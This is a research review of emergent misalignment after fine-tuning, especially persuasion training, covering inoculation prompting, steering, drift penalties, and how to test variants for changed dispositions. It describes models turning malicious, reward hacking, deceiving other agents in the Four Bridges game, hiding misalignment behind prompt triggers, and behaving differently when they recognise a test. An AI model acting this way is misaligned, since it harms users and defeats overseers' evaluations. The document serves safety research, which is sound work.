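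The helpful-only GPT-4o already scored 7% on the misalignment measure before any training on bad advice, partly because it sometimes suggested suicide to vulnerable users. Fine-tuning on harmless text written by people made this worse. An evaluator who doesn't test the helpful-only model first could blame persuasion training for a trait that was already there.

A follow-up, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (December 2025), examined the features that had become less active, many of which relate to answering questions or giving advice. The feature that weakened most is normally most active at the marker that opens each of the assistant's replies. Strengthening it brought misalignment below 1% in all the misaligned models without making them incoherent. But weakening such features in the original GPT-4o did little to make it malicious. OpenAI concludes that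 these features protect against misalignment, while the toxic and sarcastic features drive it.

If that is right, bad-advice training both strengthens a bad character and weakens the ordinary assistant. Persuasion training on honest material might only weaken the ordinary assistant. This would fit the model Chang and colleagues trained, which argued more and gave fewer balanced answers but mostly did not turn malicious. This is only a guess, but comparing such a model's features before and after training could test it.

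### Training a character directly

In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained models on a character and looked at how they then behaved, rather than starting from wrong answers. They had GPT-5 answer 6,000 ordinary questions on each of three subjects (health, careers and car maintenance) as an evil, a sycophantic or a hallucinating assistant, then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B on the answers.

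The models trained on evil answers were far more misaligned than models trained on incorrect advice, whose misalignment scores were close to zero. Evil, sycophancy and hallucination all appeared in subjects that the training had not covered, though evil appeared more weakly than the other two. Training on incorrect advice lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, but training on evil answers did not, so lost knowledge can't explain the evil models' change in behaviour.

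Su and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning sets a model's character, a hidden variable that then governs its behaviour across tasks. Their experiment supports this less strongly than it might seem to. It's not very surprising that a model trained on 6,000 openly malicious answers about health is also malicious about cars. Emergent misalignment needs explaining because models become malicious without such examples. The incorrect-advice data, which came from Wang's team, made GPT-4o badly misaligned but had almost no effect on the two smaller models Su and colleagues used. The contrast they found between training on character and training on errors may therefore depend on their choice of models.

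Still, someone who builds a training set by asking another model to reply as a ruthless manipulator is training their own model to be one, along with whatever other traits that character has. A training set of effective arguments written without that persona should be safer.

Some evidence also suggests that a model's character is only loosely unified. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues) compared the scores of OpenAI models from o3 to GPT-5.5 on a large set of alignment tests. If a single character determined behaviour on all the tests, a model that did well on one should do well on the others. The average rank correlation between tests was 0.107, and the strongest common factor accounted for 28.2% of the variation. Both figures are higher than chance would produce, but much of a model's behaviour could still come from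 habits specific to one kind of task.

### A rival explanation: cues in the prompt

Behaviour could also spread without anything like a character being involved. Fine-tuning may tie a behaviour to features of the training prompts, such as their format, their tone or a request for advice. A new prompt that shares some of these features would then bring out the behaviour, even if the subject is different.

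Some findings fit this better than they fit the persona account. Dubiński and colleagues report that after GPT-4o was trained on insecure code, changing the test questions to suggest a coding context raised its misaligned answers from 20% to 65%. A stable character shouldn't depend so much on layout. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* describes models from three families that were trained on harmful examples with a trigger in the prompt, and no good examples for contrast. The trigger alone was enough to contain the misalignment, which fell from baseline rates of 9.5–23.5%.

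Cues alone don't explain what the models say, however. Dubiński and colleagues found that a coding template brought back harmful advice, extreme views and deception on subjects unrelated to code. If it brought back only what the model had learned in coding templates, it would bring back security holes. It seems most likely that both accounts are partly right, with a persona determining what the model does and the prompt determining when. Dubiński and colleagues similarly think that training shifts the model's behaviour in general and also teaches it to behave differently in certain contexts, and that the usual remedies mostly undo the general shift.

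The persona account may also not fully explain reward hacking, according to Zershaaneh Qureshi's summary of an interview with Owain Evans, who worked on both the original emergent misalignment study and this one. A model that cheats to score well in training may have some drive to maximise reward that isn't fully part of its assistant persona. If so, correcting the persona of a persuader that learned from reward might leave that drive in place.

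### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting means asking for an unwanted trait during training so that the model shows it less when nobody asks for it. Two groups tested the idea at about the same time and agreed on the name. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and entirely in capital letters. Normally, the model picks up both habits. When every example included the system message "You always speak in Spanish", the model still learned to use capitals, but it answered in English once the message was removed.

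Their explanation is that the message makes the Spanish unsurprising to the model. Training changes a model most where the examples differ from what it would have written, and a model that has just been told to speak Spanish would have written Spanish anyway. Training therefore puts little pressure on it to change how it behaves without the message.

Adding one sentence to the training prompts, "You are a malicious, evil assistant", greatly reduced emergent misalignment in models trained to write insecure code, to exploit loopholes in how tasks are scored, or to express eccentric tastes in art and music, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. The models still learned the narrow behaviour and showed it without the sentence, which is close to ideal for an evaluator. But the message has to describe the trait. When Tan and colleagues tried a very similar message that mentioned writing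 code but not the errors in it, misalignment was as broad as before.

The second group, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), ran the experiment closest to persuasion training in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to write persuasive but toxic replies, using 24,000 examples from Change My View, a Reddit forum where people try to change others' opinions. Five of the training prompts they tested asked for a mean or harassing reply. Four of these made the model less toxic afterwards than a safety instruction at test time did. The same four also made it slightly more persuasive, according to another model's scores.

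Wichers and colleagues point out that the judge may score polite arguments higher, which could explain the gain in persuasiveness. Even so, the result suggests a model can learn to persuade from manipulative material without learning everything else in it.

The method has several weaknesses:

- It depends on wording. In a test on flattery, telling the model to "behave as if" the user's solution was correct worked much better than telling it to "respond as if" it was.
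- It may weaken with longer training. Wichers and colleagues saw early signs of this in two settings, one of which was the Reddit data.
- Two of the six models they tested became more willing to produce the unwanted behaviour when someone asked for it.
- The trainer has to know in advance which trait to ask for.

Wichers and colleagues suggest trying several prompts on the untrained model and choosing the one that brings out the unwanted behaviour most. In the four cases where this rule worked, the size of that effect correlated with later protection at 0.57 to 0.90. The rule failed for a model that didn't follow instructions to begin with.

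Both groups used supervised fine-tuning. The main evidence on reinforcement learning comes from Anthropic, where MacDiarmid and colleagues applied inoculation to models that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. According to Dubiński and colleagues, inoculation reduced emergent misalignment by 75–90%, and Anthropic has begun to use it when training Claude.

### Steering towards the trait during training

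The same approach works on activations instead of prompts. Engineers extract a persona vector, which is the difference between a model's average activations when it shows a trait and when it doesn't. They add this vector during training and remove it afterwards. When a training example is malicious, the vector already pushes the model toward malice, so training doesn't have to change the weights as much to produce it.

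In the original tests of this method, on datasets that normally make a model malicious, sycophantic or prone to fabrication, steering during training kept these traits down with little or no drop in MMLU scores. Steering against the trait after training also worked, but it made the models less capable. In a preliminary run on correct medical answers, which contain no malice, adding the "evil" vector during training did no visible damage. The model scored 72.3 on MMLU, compared with 68.8 after the same training without steering and 72.4 before any training.

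The method needs a vector that controls the trait. Such vectors exist for malice. Chang and colleagues built one for persuasion from persuasive and non-persuasive replies, but it did not make their model attempt persuasion more often. If adding a vector doesn't produce a habit, it presumably can't substitute for learning that habit during training either. But an evaluator may not want to block persuasion. Adding an "evil" vector while training on persuasive conversations could let the model learn to argue without learning to be malicious, and this seems worth trying.

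### A penalty for drift

Another approach is to let the model change on the trained task but charge it for changing elsewhere. The trainer collects a set of alignment prompts, such as requests for medical advice or questions about honesty, and adds a term to the quantity that training minimises:

training loss = error on the persuasion examples + β × drift on the alignment prompts

The usual measure of drift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the variant's probabilities for each next word have moved from the original model's. The number β sets how heavily training penalizes drift. This penalty may be necessary, because Dubiński and colleagues cite work by Soligo and others which found that broad and narrow misalignment correspond to different directions inside a model, and that fine-tuning learns the broad one by default.

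*In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) compares a KL penalty with three other defences. The researchers asked whether each one prevents broad misalignment, still allows the narrow behaviour, lets the model learn harmless tasks and keeps it coherent. These aims conflict because a high penalty weight (β) keeps the model close to the original and can stop it learning anything that calls for unusual answers, while a low β fails to prevent the misalignment.

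The conflict is greater for persuasion than for insecure code, because alignment prompts often ask about controversial subjects or invite the model to take a side, and persuasion training is supposed to change those answers. An evaluator could exclude such prompts from the penalty and keep the ones about medicine, programming or personal advice, but the penalty would then give no protection on the excluded prompts. It also doesn't directly constrain the variant under the evaluation's own system message unless some of the alignment prompts include that message.

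According to Dubiński's summary, the most effective defence Kaczér and colleagues found was to mix ordinary instruction-following examples into the training data, rather than to apply a penalty. They chose examples that an aligned model would be likely to write and a misaligned one would not.

### Adding good examples

Mixing in good data is the simplest remedy, and it looks very effective on ordinary questions. Wang and colleagues kept the dataset at 6,000 examples and varied the share of bad answers. GPT-4o stayed essentially aligned until a quarter of the health advice, or three quarters of the code, was bad. But the toxic persona feature was already more active with 5% bad answers, when the misalignment score was still zero.

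Dubiński and colleagues trained models on 6,000 recipes, a mix of fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and ordinary recipes without fish. When 20% of the recipes were poisonous, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the usual questions and did as well as the original model on a test of truthfulness. But when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of answers were misaligned. The ordinary recipes had limited the misalignment to prompts that resembled the poisonous recipes, without removing it.

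They then trained on a mix of insecure code and helpful chat, and in a separate experiment on the code first and the chat afterwards. The table shows the percentage of GPT-4o's answers that were misaligned, with and without a system message asking for the answer as Python text.

| Training | Ordinary questions | With the coding message |
|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code, 80% helpful chat | below 0.4 | 22.3 |
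| 90% insecure code, 10% helpful chat | below 0.4 | 25.0 |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 helpful chats | about 0 | 0.41 |

Dubiński and colleagues present all three as failures, which is strictly correct because the original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers with the coding message. But 0.41% is far lower than 22.3%. On these figures, good training afterwards removed most of the hidden misalignment, while good data in the mix mainly hid it. The same pattern appeared in GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1, though more misalignment may have remained in those models after the chat training.

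Wang and colleagues needed even less data to repair ordinary behaviour. They reduced a GPT-4o model's rate of misaligned answers from 17.7% to 0.1% by training it on about 140 examples of secure code. Training it on correct health advice instead reduced the rate to 0.5%. They did not test these models with coding cues, so some conditional misalignment may have remained.

Repairing the model afterwards can also remove the skill that evaluators want to keep. Repair training on secure code made the model less likely to write insecure code than repair training on health advice did. Evaluators who want a variant to stay persuasive should therefore choose repair data that is far from persuasion, and measure the skill again afterwards. Training on honest arguments would probably do more to change how the variant persuades.

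### How an inoculated trait comes back

Inoculation can hide misalignment in the same way. Dubiński and colleagues studied this with a dataset of 3,000 ordinary examples and 90 whose answers match details of Adolf Hitler's biography, such as a preference for Wagner, without naming him. The questions in those 90 examples share an unusual formatting instruction. A GPT-4.1 model trained on this data gives misaligned answers 11% of the time when test questions use the special format.

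The researchers trained more models with a system message that might explain the odd answers. One message asked the model to answer personal questions as a well-known person from the 20th century might have. These models gave misaligned answers only 2% of the time when tested with no system message, but up to 13% of the time under some other system messages. Models trained with a different inoculation message, "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", gave misaligned answers 6% of the time with no system message and 13% of the time with the inoculation message.

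The 13% rate means that inoculation failed to protect these models, but not that it made them broadly worse, because models without it gave misaligned answers between 3% and 19% of the time, depending on the system message. Inoculation did backfire on the narrower question of the model's name. Models without it said they were Hitler 31% of the time. Training with the roleplaying message mostly prevented this when the message was absent during testing, but when it was present the rate was close to 100%.

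The triggers were hard to predict. "When roleplaying, be funny!" made some models adopt the Hitler persona again up to 90% of the time and had no such effect on others, although the models differed only in the random seed used in training. "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also triggered the persona, even though it is an instruction to do the opposite. In a separate test, models were trained on insecure code with the "malicious, evil assistant" message. Even a message specifying a truthful assistant then made some of their answers misaligned, but it did not do so in the original GPT-4.1.

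In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) tried to predict which messages bring a trait back. They trained two Qwen2.5 models on five kinds of bad advice, again under the "malicious, evil assistant" message. The smaller model gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time with no system message and 48.1% of the time with the one used in training. They then tried a range of other messages and recorded the model's internal state just before it began to answer.

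A message brought back more misalignment when it put the model in an internal state closer to its average during training. The rank correlation was 0.89 for the smaller model and 0.77 for the larger. Similarity between the messages' texts was a weaker predictor (0.67 and 0.51). In a second experiment, where the suppressed habit was writing in capitals, text similarity was not a useful predictor (−0.24 and −0.19), while internal similarity predicted better than before (0.90 and 0.92). Text similarity probably failed because a message forbidding capitals is worded much like one demanding them.

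Kwon and colleagues note that these are correlations, found in one family of models and for two behaviours, so they don't prove that the internal state causes the trait to return. A developer can read the internal states of its own variant, so it could still use the method to rank thousands of possible system messages and run the slower behavioural tests only on the closest matches.

Some training choices weaken the triggers. One, as the Obvious Lies results suggested, is to train the model on its own answers. Dubiński and colleagues ranked false answers by how likely the model being trained was to write them. For DeepSeek-V3.1, misalignment under the training message rose from 0.2% with the most likely answers to 8.7% with much less likely ones. Another choice is to include written reasoning in the training data. DeepSeek's rate of misaligned answers fell from 18.4% in an earlier version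 without reasoning to 3.1% when the data showed another model reasoning that the user wanted a wrong answer.

### Training under the words "this is a persuasion evaluation"

Suppose a developer puts this sentence in the system message of every training example and uses it again when measuring how persuasive the variant has become. By analogy with the experiments above, the sentence should help keep the persuasive behaviour tied to the evaluation. But it may do little to inoculate the variant against dishonesty, because it names a setting rather than a trait. Tan's message about writing code also named only a setting, and it gave no protection.

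A better message would describe the behaviour the developer doesn't want to spread, for instance by saying that the model may invent evidence in this exercise. The developer can test the message quickly using the rule from Wichers and colleagues, by checking whether it makes the untrained model invent more evidence. If it doesn't, the message probably won't protect much during training.

The persuasion experiments did roughly the opposite. Wei's courtroom prosecutor had instructions to be honest, but its reward favoured fabrication, so it practised breaking its instructions. El and Zou also told their models to stay truthful. If the account of inoculation is right, a prosecutor with permission to fabricate should be less likely to become dishonest in other settings, even if it fabricates just as often in the courtroom. This would be easy to test by training two prosecutors that differ only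 in that instruction and comparing them on tasks that don't involve persuasion. Adding a penalty for manipulation to the reward would address a different problem, because it reduces the manipulation itself rather than its spread to other tasks.

The evaluation sentence would also be a likely trigger. That is acceptable while the developer is measuring persuasion, because the point is to see the variant at its worst. It is less acceptable if the same or similar words change the variant's other behaviour. Tests of hacking or honesty may also begin by saying that they are evaluations, and a user's request for help with a persuasive essay shares some of the trigger's wording. A message that says "this is not a persuasion evaluation" might also act as a trigger, given what happened with "never adopt any unexpected characters".

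A more distinctive message might narrow the range of triggers, but the evidence is mixed. After inoculation with the message about a 20th-century person, only close paraphrases made the models claim to be Hitler. But some messages that did not make them claim to be Hitler still brought back misaligned answers.

Reinforcement learning may be the safer way to combine inoculation with a strong skill, because the model trains on its own answers and the training can include its reasoning. Anthropic's results give some support for this. However, Anthropic measured misalignment without the inoculation message, and Dubiński and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning, so it is still unknown how a model trained this way to persuade would behave when given its own evaluation message.

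*Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* (Riché and nielsrolf, 2026) describes a related problem with interpreting such experiments. Across seven set-ups, models often learned to depend on patterns in the training prompts. Removing the inoculation message at test time removes the request, but it also makes the prompt unfamiliar, which may partly explain why a trait fades. A fair comparison would include a copy of the model trained with an irrelevant message of similar length. Tan's and Wichers's teams both ran such controls, and the irrelevant messages had much less effect, so unfamiliarity alone doesn't explain the results.

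### Whether good traits spread too

If training a model on a narrow kind of bad behavior can change its character, training it on a narrow kind of good behavior might too. Jagadeesh and colleagues, also at OpenAI, wrote realistic conversations that test fifteen traits, such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. They replaced 5% of a model's ordinary reinforcement learning data with these conversations and rewarded answers that showed the trait being tested. A comparison model received the same amount of training on ordinary data alone.

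The model with trait training did better on 44 of 53 other alignment, safety and health evaluations, and its average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. Thirty of the improvements were statistically significant, as were three of the declines. In a stricter version, the 5% consisted entirely of health conversations. That model did better on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health. For example, its score for not cheating on impossible coding tasks rose from 0.136 to 0.400. On the questions that Betley and colleagues used to find emergent misalignment, the gain was 3.7 points and could have been due to chance.

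The reward seems to have mattered more than the conversations. When the researchers kept the multi-domain conversations but rewarded general helpfulness instead, none of the ten evaluations they checked improved significantly, compared with seven under the original reward. Exposure to certain topics therefore can't easily explain the spread, and the result supports the persona account.

Trait training also made the model harder to push into bad behaviour. A prompt asking for a careless, overconfident medical persona lowered the ordinary model's average score on health tests from 0.395 to 0.144, but lowered the trait-trained model's only from 0.455 to about 0.336. Both models responded about equally to a prompt for a careful persona. Resistance to harmful prompts is good for users but makes elicitation harder, because a prompt that used to bring out a model's worst behaviour may now bring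 out less of it. Evaluators may need to train variants more often as production models become more resistant.

The trait-trained model also changed less when fine-tuned on bad medical advice. Its score on the emergent misalignment questions fell by 0.08, compared with 0.36 for a model without trait training. But that comparison model had not been through any reinforcement learning, so the resilience may come from reinforcement learning in general rather than from the good traits. If the traits are the cause, a persuasive variant built from such a model should be less likely to change character than the small open models in most of these experiments.

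Anthropic's findings are more mixed. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues trained older Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. This nearly eliminated the models' own misbehaviour in a test built on fictional dilemmas, even though giving advice is quite different from acting well. Training on stories about AIs that behave well also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave and why. Training on cases like those in the test raised the test score but made no difference in separate audits.

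In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change it only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with OpenAI's results, because the effects of both good and bad training can spread widely or stay limited to the situations used in training. The difference may depend on whether the examples teach the reason for a response or only the response itself. Some honesty training on unrelated subjects is easy to add for a persuasive variant and probably helps. The variant could still be dishonest under the evaluation message, where its training has rewarded something other than honesty.

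## Testing whether a variant's dispositions have changed

A laboratory that has trained a persuasive or deceptive variant of a model needs to test whether the variant's other dispositions changed too. No published study combines everything such a test needs, but the benchmark that Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) describe in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* comes close. They fine-tuned eight open models on thirteen datasets and compared each model before and after, using 3,202 test items on eight kinds of behaviour, including deception, sycophancy and discrimination.

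### Fix the questions before training

The evaluator should choose the questions before seeing the variant's answers. Anyone who chooses them afterwards will tend to pick those that drew bad answers, which is partly why Betley's eight well-known questions gave such a high rate of them. The evaluator should also decide beforehand which measure will determine whether the variant has changed. Testing eight behaviours under three kinds of prompt makes 24 comparisons, and at the usual 5% significance level about one of them will look like a real change even if nothing has changed.

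The test questions should not overlap with what the variant was trained on. Domingues and colleagues sorted their items into 15 subject areas and dropped those that matched the fine-tuning data. For example, they did not ask a model trained on insecure code to write malware. Overlap is harder to identify for persuasion because it is a way of speaking rather than a subject. A request for a cover letter probably overlaps with persuasion training, while a question about a drug dose probably does not.

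### Compare the variant with a control as well as the original

Fine-tuning on harmless material can also produce misaligned answers. In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned one Llama-3.1-8B model on unpopular tastes in art and another on toilet humour. The first gave misaligned answers 5.88% of the time and the second 4.52%. An evaluator who compared a persuasive variant only with the original model could easily blame rates like these on persuasion.

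To separate the effect of learning to persuade from the effect of further training in general, an evaluator can train a control, a second copy of the original model, for equally long on benign data. Ideally, the control is trained on the same prompts as the variant, but with harmless replies. Domingues and colleagues built matched controls for twelve of their thirteen datasets, and these showed almost no increase in misaligned behaviour. For a persuasive variant, the control could be trained to answer the same claims with neutral explanations. If the evaluator used reinforcement learning, the control needs as many training steps, with a reward for something harmless, such as accuracy. The difference between the variant and the original is then the total change, and the difference between the variant and the control is the part that comes from learning to persuade.

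If the variant started from a helpful-only model, that model, and not the production model, is the right original.

Training results also depend on chance, for example on the order of the examples, so evaluators should repeat training with several random seeds. One run is enough to describe one variant, but not to show what persuasion training does in general. If the training had no effect, three variants would all score worse than three controls one time in 20 by chance. With four of each, this would happen one time in 70. Domingues and colleagues trained each combination of model and dataset once, so their error margins leave out the differences between runs. Dubiński and colleagues trained three models for most of their mixtures of insecure code and harmless chat, and six for some. On one question, misaligned answers peaked at an intermediate share of insecure code and became rarer as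 the share rose further, and the extra runs showed that this was not noise.

### Test with and without the training prompt

Each model should answer the questions with no system prompt, with ordinary system prompts such as a shop's customer-service instructions, and with prompts that resemble the training. The training-like prompts should include the evaluation message, paraphrases of it, its negation, and unrelated questions in the format of the training data. Without these prompts, the evaluator would miss conditional misalignment.

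Very small cues can matter. For example, mentioning a fishing trip triggered the model trained on poisonous fish recipes. The original model and the control need to be tested on the same odd prompts, because any model might give odd answers to them.

### Separate the skill from the trait

A variant that persuades better on request hasn't necessarily changed character. The evaluator still has to measure how well the variant persuades, because if it didn't learn the skill, testing it can't show how learning the skill affects character.

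Even successful training can leave a model's dispositions unchanged for reasons unrelated to the data. Qwen3.8-27B, one of the models Domingues and colleagues tested, hardly changed on any dataset, and its overall rate of misaligned behaviour went from 13.5% to 13.7%. They suspect this is because the model's unusual design let their adapters modify the attention mechanism in only 16 of its 64 layers. A laboratory that trained all of the model's weights might get a different result.

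A sensible set of measures for the trait would start with persuasion that nobody asked for (counting arguments against a statement as well as for it), which is closest to the skill, then move to honesty, and finally to behaviour on questions unrelated to persuasion.

Honesty is the hardest of these to measure, because a false answer may be a lie or a mistake. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) separate the two by finding out what the model believes. Each of their 1,500 examples concerns a checkable fact, such as the US poverty rate in 2020. They ask the model about the fact three times in neutral terms, and add two indirect questions for yes-or-no facts. If the answers agree, they treat the shared answer as the model's belief. They count a statement as a lie if it contradicts this belief when the model has a reason to do so, such as when writing a press statement.

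A second model extracts only the asserted value from each reply, and a program compares the values. If the model's belief is false, the model is inaccurate, whether or not it lies. Ren and colleagues separately record cases where the model evades the question or has no consistent belief, and don't count them as lies.

If a variant forgot the poverty rate during training and gave the same wrong figure both times, it would therefore be less accurate but no less honest.

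MASK has already detected a change of this kind. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, 2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice, and the model's honesty score fell from 56.3% to 46.2%. With the benchmark's 1,000 public examples, chance alone would rarely produce a gap larger than about four points.

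MASK's honesty score is one minus the share of lies, so a model can raise it by becoming evasive. The model that He and colleagues trained on games of hidden identity replaced outright lies with evasion and partial lies, so its MASK score might well have improved. Evaluators should report lies, evasions and honest answers separately. MASK also leaves out lies of omission. Smith and colleagues add that it misses lies about anything other than the fact being tested, and that its labels often disagree with those of a judge that reads the whole transcript. They still expect it to detect differences between models, which is most of what a comparison of variant and original requires.

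Gupta and colleagues argue that MASK conflates deception with following instructions. This objection is more awkward for evaluators because elicitation often trains a model to follow devious prompts. A lower MASK score could then mean that the variant has become more obedient to such prompts but no more inclined to lie without them.

For behaviour on unrelated questions, a single misalignment score can hide a lot. Domingues and colleagues express each change as a share of the room left for the behaviour to get worse:

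shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

Scores on Betley's eight questions are a poor measure of deception, the trait that matters most here. Models trained on one set of wrong mathematics answers scored zero on those questions, but their average shift in deception was 0.31, which is equivalent to a rise from 50% to about 65%. The original models already deceived on 46–70% of the deception items. Across all the fine-tuned models, scores on the eight questions correlated strongly with the overall size of the change (a rank correlation of 0.84) but explained only 28% of the variation in deception.

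### Why the variant needs a baseline

Ordinary models deceive in some situations without being told to. *Four Bridges* (Casey, Simeone et al., November 2026) measured how often this happens in a game of the same name. Four AI agents have to spread out over four rooms, three with food and one "death room". An agent alone in a food room scores 2 points, two agents sharing one score 1 each, and three or more score nothing. An agent that enters the death room loses a point. Only one agent knows which room that is. The agents have 35 seconds to talk and another 35 to choose a room.

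Each of eight leading models played the informed agent in 49 games. All eight deceived the other agents in at least some games, and the average rate was 73%. The rate was 6% for GPT-5.6 Terra and 100% for Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6. Casey and colleagues define deception broadly enough to include keeping quiet. Grok mostly said nothing or went along with a plan that put another agent in the death room, whereas Opus 5 proposed the death room to another agent in 90% of its games.

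The original Opus 5 deceived in all 49 games, so this form of the game couldn't show whether a variant trained to deceive had become more deceptive. A version in which all the agents know that one of them is informed would work better. In that version, Opus 5's rate of deception fell to 18%, and GPT-5.6 Sol's fell from 90% to zero. A variant of either model that still deceived in most of those games would clearly have changed.

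A low baseline leaves more room for an increase, but 49 games would reliably reveal only a large one. For a variant of GPT-5.6 Terra, the rate would have to rise from 6% to at least about 26%.

The evaluator should also score what the variant says and does, not how the game turns out, because counting only deaths would barely distinguish an honest model from a dishonest one. At least one uninformed agent entered the death room in 94% of games. This still happened in 81% of the games in which the informed agent openly named the room, partly because the others doubted the warning.

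Casey and colleagues concede that deception is a rational strategy in the game, because every agent is told to maximise its score and the informed agent is told that its knowledge is secret. This makes the absolute deception rates hard to interpret, but it matters less when comparing two versions of one model under the same rules. They compared Qwen3.6-27B before and after honesty training, and the share of games in which it deceived fell from 86% to 6%. The game can evidently detect a change in disposition, at least towards honesty.

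### How many answers are enough

Suppose the variant gives no bad answers to 300 questions. If its true rate of bad answers were p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which is about 5% when p is 1%. The evaluator can therefore rule out rates above roughly 1% with 95% confidence, but not lower rates. When no answers are bad, this upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of answers.

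Showing that two models differ takes more data. If p₁ and p₂ are their true rates, the number of answers needed from each is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level, and 0.84 to 80% power, the chance of detecting a real difference. Distinguishing a rate of 1% from 3% takes about 770 answers per model, and distinguishing 1% from 2% takes about 2,300.

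These figures assume independent answers, and a hundred answers to the same question aren't independent. If the variant has picked up a bad attitude to money, it will show in many of its answers about quick cash and perhaps in none about boredom. Statisticians describe this with the intraclass correlation, ρ, which measures how much more alike two answers to one question are than answers to different questions. With m answers per question, the total is worth only

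effective answers = total answers / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The table shows what 800 answers are worth if ρ is 0.1, a value chosen for illustration.

| Questions | Answers to each | Effective answers |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100 | 73 |
| 80 | 10 | 421 |
| 400 | 2 | 727 |
| 800 | 1 | 800 |

With eight questions, the effective number of answers cannot exceed 80, however often each question is repeated. Asking both models the same questions recovers some of the lost precision, because differences in how provocative the questions are partly cancel out. Repeated answers count in full if the evaluator cares only about those eight questions, but a claim about character covers far more.

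In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) provide a real example of many answers per question failing to make up for too few questions. They collected 50 or 100 answers to every question and tested whether the questions that drew bad answers from a misaligned model had also drawn bad answers from its pre-trained version, before any instruction training. The average correlation was similar on both sets of questions, at 0.28 on a set of 24 and 0.30 on a set of 320. However, the correlation was statistically significant for none of the 16 models tested on the small set, but for six of the seven tested on the larger one.

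In the full design, the original model, three variants and three controls each give 770 answers under each of three kinds of prompt, for a total of 16,170 answers. That is too many for a person to read comfortably, so evaluators use another model as the judge.

### What judges get wrong

Even a good judge can make small differences between models harder to detect. Liu and colleagues checked their judge against human labels on 320 answers, with the labellers blind to the experimental condition. The judge flagged 85.1% of the misaligned answers and passed 98.9% of the others. If a judge with those error rates scored two models that gave misaligned answers 1% and 3% of the time, it would flag about 1.9% and 3.6% of their answers. Because the gap is smaller and the noise greater, the evaluator would need about 1,500 answers per model instead of 770. For the model at 1%, more than half of the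 flagged answers would be false alarms.

At such low rates, this judge would flag about 15 out of 770 answers for one model and 28 for the other, few enough for people to check. People should also read a random sample of the answers it passed, since it misses about one bad answer in seven.

Less careful scoring can distort results more. When Gupta and colleagues re-scored the same answers with different judges and slightly different rules, such as whether an answer exactly on the cut-off counts, the misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. High agreement with people doesn't guarantee reliable scoring either. Gupta and colleagues audited a deception benchmark with a reported 97.1% agreement and found that 18% of its scenarios lacked the facts needed to decide whether the model had deceived anyone.

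Comparisons made with one fixed judge are more reliable. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), more than 96% of 75 training runs reduced misalignment, whichever cut-off between 20 and 40 on a 100-point scale the researchers used. Evaluators should therefore score all the models with the same judge and rules, without telling the judge which model wrote each answer, and trust the differences between models more than each model's rate.

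Incoherent answers are a common source of error, because a rambling reply about medicine can look dangerous. Domingues and colleagues score coherence separately and exclude incoherent answers. But the share of coherent answers from Qwen3-8B fell by 26.5 percentage points on average after fine-tuning, and the answers that remained may not be typical. Domingues and colleagues also test general knowledge, arithmetic and instruction-following, and flag any model that gets worse at these by more than five points while becoming more misaligned. Ministral-3-14B, which changed the most, lost 6.7 points, so some of its apparent misalignment may reflect lost ability.

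A judge may mark a persuasive variant's answer as manipulative even when the advice is honest and sound, for example when someone asks whether to accept a job and the variant argues passionately for it. The judge should therefore record separately whether the answer tries to persuade, whether it says anything false, and whether following it would cause harm. If only the attempts to persuade increase, the variant's disposition has changed, but much less seriously than in emergent misalignment.

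Judges disagree about persuasion too. When Kowal and colleagues gave five judge models the same conversations on plainly harmful topics, the share of GPT-4o's replies counted as attempts to persuade ranged from 57% to 74%, depending on the judge. In *Four Bridges*, three judges from different companies answered only narrow questions about each message, without being told who knew what or how the game ended. Fixed rules then turned each judge's labels into a verdict on the agent's conduct, and the three verdicts agreed in 346 of 392 games. The same method would suit a persuasion test well.

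### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently when it classifies a conversation as a test, and telling it that the conversation is real doesn't reliably change that classification. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment*, Baek, Li and colleagues (2026) told several models that they were serving real users, but the models still classified the conversation as an evaluation 15–55% of the time. Text in the style of an AI researcher, with technical vocabulary and citations, raised this rate by 13 to 27 percentage points compared with ordinary prose. Models that reason before answering were more likely to classify a conversation as an evaluation than versions that don't.

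A model's awareness that it is being tested could bias the results in either direction. The usual fear is that a model hides its bad behaviour during tests, but Baek and colleagues suggest that some models may misbehave because they sense that researchers hope to see something interesting. They also found that training models to be more sycophantic made them more sensitive to signs of an evaluation. Persuasion training could conceivably do the same, and the variant would then differ from the original in how it responds to tests as well as in character.

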